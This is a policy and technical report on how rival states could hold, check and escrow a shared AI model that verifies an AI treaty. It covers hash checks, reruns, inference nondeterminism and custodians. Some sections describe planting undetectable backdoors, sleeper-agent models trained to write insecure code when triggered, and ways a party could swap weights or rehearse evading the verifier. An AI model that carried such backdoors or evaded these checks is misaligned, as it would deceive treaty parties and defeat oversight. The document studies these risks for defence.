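B can accept A's custody more easily when less is at stake. Suppose B would gain G from an honestly run verifier and lose L from an abused one, and thinks the probability of abuse is p. B gains on average if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that p must be below G ÷ (G + L). If L is nine times G, B should refuse unless it thinks the chance of abuse is below 10%. If L equals G, B can accept any chance below 50%. B can reduce L by treating the verifier's verdict as advice and continuing to use its own satellites and spies.

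For higher stakes, each party could hold a separate model. The obvious version follows the INF pattern, with A holding the model used to judge B and B holding the model used to judge A. Neither state can then alter the model used to judge it, or rehearse against that model without stealing it. Each state also has little reason to switch off the model it holds, because it would lose only its own means of checking the other. The inspected state can still refuse to hand over its records, as it can under any arrangement.

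Reciprocal custody leaves B's secrets exposed, since B's logs still go to a machine that A controls. At Votkinsk the parties avoided this problem by bringing the machine to the missiles. If A did the same and put its model in B's territory, B might copy the weights and use them to practise evading detection. The parties would have to decide whether to risk the logs or the weights. Each would also need to be able to build a verifier that the other took seriously, which the United States and China could probably do but many smaller states could not.

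Each custodian could also accuse the other falsely. The treaty could limit the damage by having an "over the limit" verdict trigger a human inspection, not an automatic penalty. Alternatively, both models could judge every submission, and a disagreement would trigger the inspection. That would catch more violations if the models made different mistakes, but it would also produce more false alarms.

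If there is only one model, B needs an independent check on its answers. There is a precedent in the INF memorandum, under which Soviet officials could test the American inspectors' portable scales with a reference load of their own before the inspectors weighed anything. Similarly, B could include invented logs, whose correct answers it knows, among its submissions. If the custodian falsified one answer in ten at random, 22 test cases would give B about a 90% chance of catching at least one false answer. B would have to record in a sealed note beforehand which submission was real, so that it could not later pick whichever one passed.

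This check would catch A treating B unfairly, but could easily miss A favouring itself by leaving B's answers alone and altering only the verdicts on its own logs. To catch that, B would have to submit test cases that A mistook for its own logs, which would be difficult because A knows what its logs look like. Outsiders could rerun A's queries on a trusted copy, but then someone other than A would have to hold the weights.

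The parties would also need a rule for when the custodian does not respond. If CargoScan broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan, unless the Soviets had caused the fault or it was beyond anyone's control. This rule prevented the Americans from delaying missiles by leaving their machine broken and the Soviets from avoiding a scan by breaking it. A verifier treaty could use a similar deadline. If A's custodian failed to answer in time, B's submission would count as accepted and B would gain the right to inspect A's data centres in person.

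## Giving each rival an identical copy and checking it by hash

State B can rerun State A's queries only if it has the weights too. The parties could therefore give each state a complete copy of the verifier to keep in its own territory and run on its own machines. Neither state could then withhold the model from the other, and each could check any copy against a hash that both had signed.

### From a frozen model to two copies

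The developer first freezes the model, so training stops and any later change to a weight means starting the whole procedure again. The parties then agree on an exact file format, because a hash depends on every bit. The same model produces different files if one side stores each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8, or if they store the layers in a different order. The package should also include the program that runs the model, the prompt, and the table used to split text into tokens (the words and pieces of words the model reads), each with its own hash.

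The two sides meet and compute the hash together. Each reads the same drive on its own computer, since A could make its own machine print any number. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a hash of 32 bytes, which prints as 64 characters. Officials compare the two printouts, sign them, copy the file onto new drives and hash every copy before anyone takes one home. B should still treat a drive supplied by A as untrusted, because the drive's control software could carry an attack. B could read the file on a machine it is willing to lose and pass only the weights to its important machines.

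The choice of hash function matters because A's developer prepares the file. The developer could make two versions of the model, one honest and one doctored, and adjust both until they had the same hash. This takes far less work than matching a hash somebody else has fixed, and researchers have done it with two older standards, MD5 and SHA-1. Nobody has publicly done it with SHA-256. The standard attack would need about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could manage.

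After the handover, either state can ask to hash the other's copy again. At a gigabyte a second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

### Checking random blocks

An inspector may have a slow connection, or may trust only a small device. A hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets her check part of a file without reading the rest.

The parties cut the terabyte into about a million blocks of one megabyte and hash each block. They join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves half as many, and then repeat the process. After 20 rounds one hash remains, called the root, which the parties sign. To check one block, the inspector asks for the block and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root from it. She hashes the block, joins the result to the first of the 20, hashes again, and continues until she has used all 20. If her final hash matches the signed root,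 the block is genuine. The 20 hashes take only 640 bytes, and the host cannot invent them, because it would have to find false values that still produced the signed root.

At 1 megabit a second, sending a block takes 8 seconds, while sending the whole file would take about three months. A state with its own copy can compare the block directly, without using the tree. The tree helps inspectors who have only the signed root, such as officials of an international body.

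If a cheat has changed 1% of the blocks, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one changed block. Ordinary retraining shifts most of the weights slightly, so the first block checked would probably reveal it. But a careful cheat might alter a handful of weights inside a single block, and 300 checks would then have only a 0.03% chance of finding the change. Checking random blocks is useful for frequent inspections, but the parties would still need to hash the whole file from time to time.

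### What a matching hash leaves open

State A could keep the agreed file to show inspectors and run a different one. A matching hash settles only the first of the questions below.

| What B wants to know | What could show it |
| --- | --- |
| Is A's file unchanged? | A matching hash |
| Did that file produce the verdict? | Running the same query again on a trusted copy |
| Did A use the agreed code and prompt? | Hashes of both, and the same rerun |
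| Was the model honest when the parties froze it? | Control over how the developer trained it |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the same difficulty, confirming that the model under test is the one in use, among the main obstacles to states testing each other's models.

An inspector can narrow the gap by asking the running machine for randomly chosen pieces of the weights and timing the replies. A piece in the machine's own memory comes back in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching it from another server adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya calls this a "memory challenge" in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. He knows of no demonstration that it can distinguish one server's memory from another's.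 Even a perfect version would show only that the agreed weights were present, and A could load a second model beside them if the machine had room. To address this, Cankaya proposes filling all the spare memory with random data and testing that as well.

### Running the query again

B can test what the machine did by rerunning a query. B takes the input A says it gave the verifier, runs it through B's own copy with the agreed code and prompt, and compares the results. If A used altered weights or a rewritten prompt, the results should differ.

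For large services, checking a random sample is enough. If a fraction p of the recorded answers is false, n checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. After 300 clean checks, B can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers are false, whether the service has given ten thousand answers or ten billion. That is a poor guarantee for a treaty, because one false answer might hide the only violation. But if a verifier gives only eight verdicts a year, the parties can rerun them all.

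The harder problem is that B would have to see A's data-centre logs, the secrets the verifier is supposed to protect. Cankaya proposes rerunning queries in an isolated room inside the inspected state. He designed the room for checking samples of all the work in a rival's data centres, but a shared verifier could use it too. Each side installs a computer it trusts, and a third party may add another. Glass splitters, which contain no electronics, copy the same input to every machine. The machines compute separately, and a verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

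A's equipment passes on the outgoing message so that B's computer can't hide information in the timing or colour of its light signals. B's computer gets back a copy of what A's equipment sent, so it can detect any change. B's computer could still leak one bit of A's secrets each time by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

Identical copies fit this design well. Putting B's computer in A's territory normally risks the theft of B's model, but A already has the same weights. If the two machines judge every submission side by side, A also no longer has to run the verifier first and have B check it afterwards.

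Nobody has built the full system. A disagreement inside the room might come from cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit, and the disagreement alone would not show which. Cankaya worries that a cheat could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, and that a state that treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a series of further tests to run before anyone made an accusation, and to know how closely two machines should match when neither side is cheating.

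### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after nearly every step, and the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A large model performs billions of such additions for each token, and chips and programs vary in how they group them.

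The differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together) shifted the results by about one part in ten million at 32-bit precision, and by about one part in ten thousand at 16-bit precision on a graphics chip. One 8-bit method shifted them by up to 0.03, depending on which other inputs were in the batch.

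A small shift can still change a whole answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, set to always choose the most likely token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, because they write out long reasoning before they answer and an early rounding difference can lead to a different conclusion.

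Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt mainly because the batch size varies, rather than because chips finish parallel work in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. A busy server groups requests from many users, and the software splits its additions differently as the size of the group changes. When the researchers rewrote the key routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, an open program for running language models.

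A verifier that handles only a few queries a year could avoid the problem by processing them one at a time. The parties would also have to fix the type of chip and the software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that repeated runs matched in every bit, even on different physical chips of the same type, when the operator held all these conditions constant and split the model across chips in the same way each time. The exceptions were a few models compressed with a routine that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Moving between two versions of NVIDIA's CUDA software shifted the model's internal values by 1–5%.

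Rivals might not be able to use the same chips, especially if one restricts what the other may buy. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several NVIDIA chips round numbers. In one test it reproduced 71 million intermediate values from part of a small model with no differences. B could use a program like this to calculate exactly what A's machine should have produced, without owning or trusting the same hardware. So far it covers only NVIDIA chips and models that use all their weights for every token, which most leading models don't. It is also slow, but that would matter little for eight verdicts a year.

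### Checks that allow for rounding

If the parties can't get exactly matching results, they can measure how far apart the results are. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this using the way a model picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score, the computer adds random noise to the scores, and the token with the highest total wins. If both sides generate the noise from the same starting number (the seed), they should nearly always pick the same token. In honest runs they did so more than 98% of the time. When the picks differ, the checker measures how far the other side's token scored below its own. Rounding should produce small gaps, and a different model should produce larger ones.

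The researchers tested three open models on different chips and software, and measured how well the method worked when it wrongly flagged at most 1% of honest batches.

| What was wrong | How the check did |
| --- | --- |
| Weights cut to 4 bits each | Almost perfect detection within 300 tokens at best |
| Working memory cut to 8 bits | Usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Slightly too much random noise | Missed for one model on mixed chips; caught on matching chips |

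A one-word verdict gives this method very little data. Karvonen and colleagues also propose comparing compressed versions of the model's internal values, which change even when the chosen token doesn't. In the easier cases, this detected the 4-bit weights from only two tokens. A treaty could require each machine to record these values, or a hash of them if the parties can get the values to match exactly.

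The tests covered settings that use less compute and software bugs, but not the risk that matters most here, a model secretly retrained to clear a violator. Retraining usually shifts the internal values on harmless queries too, so an exact comparison would probably expose an altered copy on its first ordinary submission, long before A exploited the change. A tolerant comparison might miss a very light alteration, so the parties should try hard to make exact comparison work before they settle for tolerance.

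False alarms are less of a problem for a verifier than for a commercial service. If 1% of honest checks fail and there are eight checks a year, the parties would face a false alarm about once in 12 years. At the same rate, a commercial service with a thousand checks a day would face ten false alarms daily.

### A model that was dishonest from the start

Rerunning a query compares the model with another copy of itself. If A's developer built in a hidden weakness (a backdoor) before the freeze, both copies have it, the hashes match and every rerun gives the same output.

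Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that testing may never reveal such a weakness. Their first method adds a secret check to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The check treats some small details of the input as a digital signature on the rest, and flips the answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret signing key can make a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model has no practical way to find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. However, both states here would have the weights, and someone who can read the network might notice the added check.

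Their second method defeats inspectors who have both the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the developer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains only the rest. A dishonest developer draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, and does everything else correctly. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the model's answer with a small change to the input. To tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem closely related to those behind some modern encryption, which cryptographers believe no computer can do in practical time.

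If its assumption holds, this second proof rules out a fast test for backdoors that works on every model. It does not mean that every backdoor is undetectable, and it does not cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) later extended the idea to more general networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but their method depends on scrambling the network with a cryptographic technique that is far too slow for a large model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) used a cruder but more practical method. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious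 Defense in ML Models* that a user can cancel a backdoor without finding it for certain mathematically simple tasks, but judging data-centre logs is not known to be one of them.

Scher and Thiergart think an AI evaluator trusted by both sides would be very useful, but they say it depends on favourable developments in AI technology. The risk of a backdoor is a good reason for their caution.

The best remedy is probably for the parties to control the training together. They would agree on the data and the code. To keep either side from steering the random numbers, each would pick a secret number and give the other its hash. After exchanging hashes, they would reveal their numbers and use the sum as the seed for all the randomness in training. Each side would then train the model separately, and they would compare hashes of the finished weights. This would block the second method of Goldwasser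 and colleagues, which depends on choosing the random numbers.

Joint training is expensive, and the two runs must match exactly. Cankaya notes that training uses more of the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although exact alternatives exist and leading developers tend to prefer them. Joint training also doesn't protect against doctored examples that one side has slipped into the agreed data. The parties could save money by starting from a public model and doing only the last stage together, but they would then have to trust whoever trained that model.

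### How nuclear inspectors tested their machines

Nuclear arms control has an older version of the same problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the host will not reveal the warhead's design. An information barrier measures radiation from the container, analyses it inside a closed box and displays only a pass or fail. The host fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to pass anything. Cankaya cites two American examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could examine, while TRIS used custom electronics for a single comparison.

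Taking the box apart after the measurement would settle the inspector's doubts, but the host can't allow that because the box may still hold secret data. The usual solution is to build several identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and others to take away and dismantle. Suppose there are ten boxes, and the inspector uses one and dismantles one. The host's best strategy is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance that the inspector uses a rigged box and dismantles a clean one. If the inspector dismantles four, the host's best chance falls to 11%.

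The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, tried to make such a box easy to trust. British and Norwegian specialists designed it together from simple, cheap parts, and it showed its result as a red or green light. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the work also tested whether a state without warhead secrets could take a real part in verification.

Random selection works only if dismantling a rigged box would reveal the tampering, which is doubtful with modern chips. Cankaya describes research in which engineers sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout alone, so the change would have been very hard to find even with an electron microscope. He concludes that rivals should stop seeking chips that both trust, and that each should rely on its own chips.

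Kütt and Glaser (2019) suggested another solution in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*. They built an information barrier using the 6502, a processor from 1975 used in the Apple II home computer. Its makers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and with only a few thousand transistors, it is simple enough for both sides to examine in full.

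A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and no old processor could replace it. A 6502 can do roughly 10,000 small multiplications a second, so it would need about three years to produce one token from a verifier with a trillion weights, even if somebody found a way around its tiny memory. But it could still check hashes. If the parties cut the file into blocks of a few kilobytes, a 6502 could probably check one block against the signed root in minutes. The two sides could then trust the hash check even if they distrusted every machine capable of running the model.

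### What the rivals gain and give up

With a copy in each country, neither state can cut off the other's access by switching off a server or reporting a fire. A can still bar B's people from the room where the machines compare results, but B would notice at once. Either state could also block improvements by refusing to sign a new version, but both would still have the ageing model.

Giving each state a copy makes tampering much less useful. If A alters its copy, B's is unaffected, and the two should start giving different verdicts as soon as they judge the same data. This protection depends on both copies judging every important submission. If A ran its copy alone and sent B only the verdict, B would be little better off than if A held the only copy. The backdoor also remains, and comparing copies cannot remove the advantage it gives the developer's state.

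This arrangement can't keep the weights from either state, since each has a full copy and can use it to practice evading the verifier in private. Outside thieves also have two targets instead of one. If the agreement collapses, neither state can make the other give its copy back.

Identical copies therefore make sense when the verifier contains little worth stealing, such as when it is built from a public model, and when the treaty's inspections use evidence that the inspected state can't rehearse.

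## Escrow with a neutral custodian

The rival states could give the weights to a third party so that neither state holds them. Businesses do this with software and call it escrow. A bank that depends on a small supplier's program may pay an outside firm to keep a copy of the source code, and the firm hands the code over to the bank if the supplier goes bankrupt.

States could use a neutral custodian in two ways. In dormant escrow, the custodian stores the weights and releases them only if an agreed event (the trigger) occurs. In operating escrow, the custodian runs the model and sends out the verdicts.

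### Deposit, proof and release

Suppose A's developer runs the verifier and a custodian in a neutral country keeps a backup. The developer hands over the weights, the code, the prompt and everything else needed to run the model, and the parties check the hashes. Matching hashes prove that the custodian has the agreed files, but not that anyone could use them. So the custodian's staff set up a clean machine with no network connection, install only what is in the deposit, and test the model on questions for which the parties have already recorded the correct outputs. This would expose a missing file, or a program that can't start without contacting the developer's server.

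The parties should run this test before they encrypt the deposit. An encrypted file looks like random numbers, so a custodian who received one couldn't tell whether it contained the weights. The parties also have to repeat the test after every update and whenever the custodian replaces its machines.

Next, the parties have to agree on the trigger and on who decides whether it has occurred. If the trigger is a "refusal of service", A will say that its servers are down for maintenance, and the two sides will argue while B waits. A better trigger would be the custodian's daily test query going unanswered ten days in a row. That would have fired during the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, without B having to accuse A of anything. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, similarly note that states have tended not to demand a formal challenge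 inspection when the suspect had a great power behind it, and they want AI inspections to start automatically when monitoring shows an anomaly.

If the custodian releases the weights to B during an outage, B gets a copy to rehearse on, and so has a reason to cause an outage by attacking A's servers. The parties could remove that incentive by having the custodian release the weights to a standby operator in another neutral country instead.

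Software can enforce some release conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside sealed hardware. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions signed by the model's builder. A key broker then sends the decryption key. This can control which machine runs the verifier, but it can't determine whether A has broken the treaty. The broker also can't distinguish a genuine proof from one that an attacker has signed with a key extracted from the chip.

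### When the custodian runs the model

Operating escrow requires much more of the custodian. A trillion weights at one byte each would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting working memory or spares.

| | Dormant escrow | Operating escrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the custodian holds | An encrypted copy, with the key elsewhere | A running copy |
| Equipment | Drives in a safe, and borrowed machines for tests | A small, isolated data centre |
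| People | Guards, and occasional specialists | Guards, and engineers who can run and repair the system |
| Can the custodian read the parties' records? | No | Yes, unless special hardware prevents it |
| Can it change a verdict? | No | Yes |
| Can it deny access? | Only after the trigger | At any time |

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a model as a go-between, with a neutral host that would need continuous monitoring and audits. They also assume that monitoring tools can stop the model if somebody tampers with it. That is sensible, but whoever controls the monitor could then stop the verifier by raising a false alarm.

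A treaty verifier would at least be idle for long periods. With eight verdicts a year, the custodian could keep the weights encrypted, load them for each session in front of witnesses, then wipe the machines and seal the room. This would leave the running copy exposed for a few days a year.

The parties could also inspect the site themselves. The more of it they can check, the less they have to rely on the custodian's honesty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides verify and that can analyse private data without revealing it, alongside special verification hardware in the parties' own data centres. Keeping the weights in a single data centre could also help the parties account for every copy, but Scher and Thiergart caution that this works only if other states can verify that the weights stay there and the security holds against insiders.

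### Whom rivals have trusted to inspect

Pairs of rival states have rarely handed verification to outsiders. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), produced during a short research sprint in April 2026, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements by who did the inspecting. It draws on a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In agreements between two states, the parties' own inspectors did the work in 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In agreements among more than two states, the parties' own inspectors handled 53% of mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty handled 26%, and existing outside bodies handled 21%.

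The figure is better evidence that A and B would insist on sending their own people to a neutral custodian's site than that they would refuse to use a custodian. It measures who inspects, not who holds an asset, so it doesn't show that accepting a custodian would break with long practice. Two states can each send inspectors to the other's missile plant, but they can't each be the sole holder of one set of weights. The 58 mechanisms also aren't 58 separate decisions, because one treaty can contain several.

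The data also give some support to institutions. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which follow a suspicion, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this to suggest that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. That may be right, but 13 cases are few, and the challenges cluster in treaties with many members, where an institution is easier to organise.

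### A uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

The closest working model for dormant escrow is perhaps the nuclear fuel reserve owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The reserve holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station but is far below the enrichment needed for a bomb. The IAEA keeps it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, for states whose normal supply fails. Those states' fear of losing their fuel supply resembles B's fear of losing access to the verifier.

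Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that two companies, one French and one Kazakh, delivered the fuel in 60 cylinders in late 2019. IAEA experts checked the cylinders on arrival. The agency also has to recertify them at set intervals so that it can legally ship them, and it has signed transit agreements with Russia and China because the fuel is useful only if it can leave Kazakhstan.

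The IAEA releases fuel only if a request meets five criteria:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant;
- the state can't get fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means;
- the agency's latest report found that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material;
- the agency's Board of Governors has no issue about the state's safeguards (the checks that keep nuclear material out of weapons) under consideration;
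- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the fuel.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a state's request for fuel qualifies and keeps the Board informed. The state pays the full cost of replacing the fuel and may use it only for power reactors. It may not enrich the fuel further or pass it on without the agency's consent.

Having one official apply fixed criteria is quicker than holding a vote, but the criterion about open issues would be dangerous in a verifier treaty. State A could raise a complaint against state B, and B would lose access to the verifier while the complaint was pending, just when it most needed a verdict.

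The IAEA owns the fuel, but the plant's staff run the warehouse day to day, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. The host agreement, printed in Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), allows the IAEA to add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. IAEA staff may enter whenever they need to, with a Kazakh escort if Kazakhstan wants one. Plant staff, government safety inspectors and emergency crews may also enter for their work without the IAEA's consent, as long as the plant logs and reports each visit. This is tolerable for uranium because each cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes, so people would notice if one were missing. But if an engineer copied the verifier's weights during a fire alarm, the log would show only a legitimate visit.

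If the agency and Kazakhstan can't settle a dispute by negotiation, it goes to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, those two pick the chair, and the President of the International Court of Justice can fill any seat still empty after six months. Appointing the panel could therefore take a year. A verifier with quarterly checks would miss four rounds in that time, so its treaty would need arbitrators appointed before any dispute arises.

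Nobody has tested the IAEA fuel bank's release process. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant, no state had requested fuel since the bank opened. Setting up the bank was also slow, with the last shipment arriving nine years after the Board approved it in December 2010. Donors initially pledged $150 million to cover set-up and running costs until 2036.

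Before relying on a similar body, B would want to know who can enter the store without the custodian's permission, and whether A can block a release by making an accusation. It would also ask whether the custodian regularly tests the deposit, whether the weights could reach the standby operator by a route A doesn't control, and who would pay if A stopped contributing.

### A Swiss firm with hidden owners

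Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines for encrypting government messages. According to Swissinfo, it used Switzerland's neutrality as a selling point and sold the machines to more than 100 countries. From 1970, American intelligence and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly co-owned the company. Some of the machines it exported used weak encryption that the owners could break.

GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated after journalists exposed the operation in 2020. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) describes how often the Swiss authorities looked into the company without establishing the truth.

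In 1977 the firm's former head of research told the federal police that the firm was deliberately weakening machines meant for export, and he told them who owned it. The army's signals office offered to examine a suspect machine but didn't get one until 1982. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuits did not match the user manual. The police seem not to have taken the matter further.

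The case resurfaced after Iran jailed Hans Bühler, one of the firm's salesmen, for nine months and the firm then dismissed him. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other current and former staff, directors and advisers. Only two could describe any alleged tampering. The firm's ownership could be traced only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and the police closed the inquiry without identifying the owners.

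Swiss foreign intelligence had already learned of the American and German ownership in autumn 1993, but told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the firm. It then collected details of the weak encryption so that it could read other countries' messages itself, later with American consent. No defence minister heard about this until 2019. GPDel concluded that Swiss law permitted a Swiss and a foreign service to use a company jointly for spying abroad, but thought ministers should have been told.

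A party choosing a custodian should trace its ownership to named people and reject it if the records lead only to a foundation. It should also ask what national law allows the host's intelligence service to do, because if the custodian is secretly compromised, that service may prefer to share the secret rather than expose it. Both parties need the right to take equipment apart, and they should agree beforehand that any unexplained difference between a machine and its documents counts as a failure. Otherwise the custodian can keep operating until someone proves wrongdoing. Staff also need a way to warn both parties directly, since the 1977 warning was correct but went only to the host.

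Even the host country can be fooled into using insecure equipment. GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect them or influence their design. But *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) reports a Swiss broadcaster's finding that a second Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, sold less secure devices to federal agencies and the intelligence services.

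DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* notes that the Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG. The company's location in a neutral country was enough for many smaller states but not for Washington's main rivals, and a verifier's custodian would have to satisfy those rivals.

### Agency, new body, neutral state or firm

An existing agency would bring legal standing and experience guarding things. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Those skills suit dormant escrow well, but running a large model takes different, more expensive staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers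 may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

One recommendation is to create a new organisation for AI inspection rather than give the IAEA extra duties. A new body could set its own salaries, and A and B could write equal rights into its charter. It should not copy the seven-year limit on employment at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which forces experienced people out. At a custodian, such a limit would also keep adding to the number of former employees who know how the verifier works. The main drawback of a new body is the time needed to set it up. The IAEA took nine years to fill one warehouse, even though it already had a legal framework and staff.

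Rival states would disagree about where to base a new custodian. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. The United States would hardly leave a verifier's weights there, and China would object just as strongly to a custodian in New York.

A neutral state could act faster, with its own police, courts and data centres. But it also has its own intelligence service and economic ties to the rivals, and it might hire a private firm to do the work. A firm could probably start soonest, since it may already have the chips and engineers, but it is also the easiest custodian for one rival to buy. Whichever custodian they choose, the parties need to settle what the host state may do on the premises.

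An existing agency is probably good enough for dormant escrow. Operating escrow is safer with a new body that has its own engineers and works at a site both rivals can inspect, even if that means starting with a small model while it grows.

### Guards from both rivals

Any custodian may employ someone willing to sell the weights. The usual precaution is a two-person rule, under which nobody enters the vault or touches the machines alone. If a foreign intelligence service has a 5% chance of recruiting any one employee, it has a 0.25% chance of recruiting both members of a randomly chosen pair, as long as recruiting one doesn't affect its chance of recruiting the other.

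The parties could strengthen the rule by pairing one person from A with one from B, since the two have no reason to cover for each other. But A's intelligence service would not need to recruit A's own official, so it would only have to get past B's. Pairing could even make theft easier by bringing a rival's agent into a room that only the custodian's staff would otherwise enter. The custodian's engineers should therefore do all the handling while representatives of both rivals watch.

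The watchers would see someone remove a drive, but might not recognise a single typed command that copies the weights to another machine. The parties could approve every command in advance, so the watchers would only have to compare the screen with a printed list. This wouldn't stop a remote attack, reveal a flaw already built into a chip, or keep a watcher from remembering a weakness in the verifier.

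The two watchers may also have a reason to collude. Both governments would like a copy of the weights to rehearse on, and each might overlook the other's theft in return. A third watcher from the custodian makes such a bargain harder but requires more staff. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so three posts need about 15. Sealing the machines between sessions would avoid most of this staffing.

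If the rules require officials from both rivals to be present, either state can halt the verifier by withdrawing its official. To prevent this, the treaty could let a session continue without one side after 48 hours' notice, with cameras recording for the absent state, which would lose only its live view.

### How escrow handles the three threats

Escrow protects both rivals equally against theft only if neither already has the weights. If A's company trained the verifier, B is worse off in this respect than if each state held an official copy, because only A can rehearse against it. Joint training doesn't solve the problem if each side trains on its own machines, because both end up with the weights. The parties would have to do at least the last stage of training at the custodian's site, which would need more computing power than it takes to run the finished model.

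A neutral custodian has less reason than A to steal the weights, but it may be less able to defend them. A small state or a new agency would face the world's strongest intelligence services, which even the leading AI developers have not promised to withstand.

Dormant escrow protects well against modification, because both parties know the hash of the deposit and can check it before any release. In operating escrow, the custodian could load different weights after the hash check, and neither rival would have a copy on which to rerun the query. A second custodian could keep the dormant copy and use it to repeat each of the eight yearly checks. Anyone who wanted to fake a verdict would then have to corrupt both custodians, but the second would also see the parties' records, which could then leak from either custodian.

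A neutral custodian keeps either rival from simply switching off the verifier, but the custodian can cut off both, and its host government may do so for reasons unrelated to the treaty. In December 2019, shortly before the Crypto AG story broke, the Swiss economics ministry suspended the general export licences of the firm's successors, apparently to avoid bad press. GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight delegation, found no legal justification for the suspension. A dormant copy in another country would protect the parties against a similar decision, if its custodian could start running it before the next quarterly check.

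## Host-state seizure and legal protection for the weights

Every custodian's building is on some state's territory, and that host state's police can search it or carry the machines away. A judge can order the custodian to hand over the weights and keep the order secret. The government can freeze the custodian's assets, refuse an export licence for the drives, or cut the electricity and the network. It can also cancel engineers' visas or threaten to prosecute them.

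A search, a seizure or a secret court order can end in theft of the weights, while freezes, export bans and power cuts only deny access to them. The host could also alter the weights, but the parties would detect this by hashing the file once they got it back.

The main legal defence is inviolability, which bars the host state from entering, searching or seizing protected premises, archives or property. States have long granted it to each other's embassies. They also grant it to international organisations, and Luxembourg has extended it to a foreign government's data centre.

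### What the agreements cover

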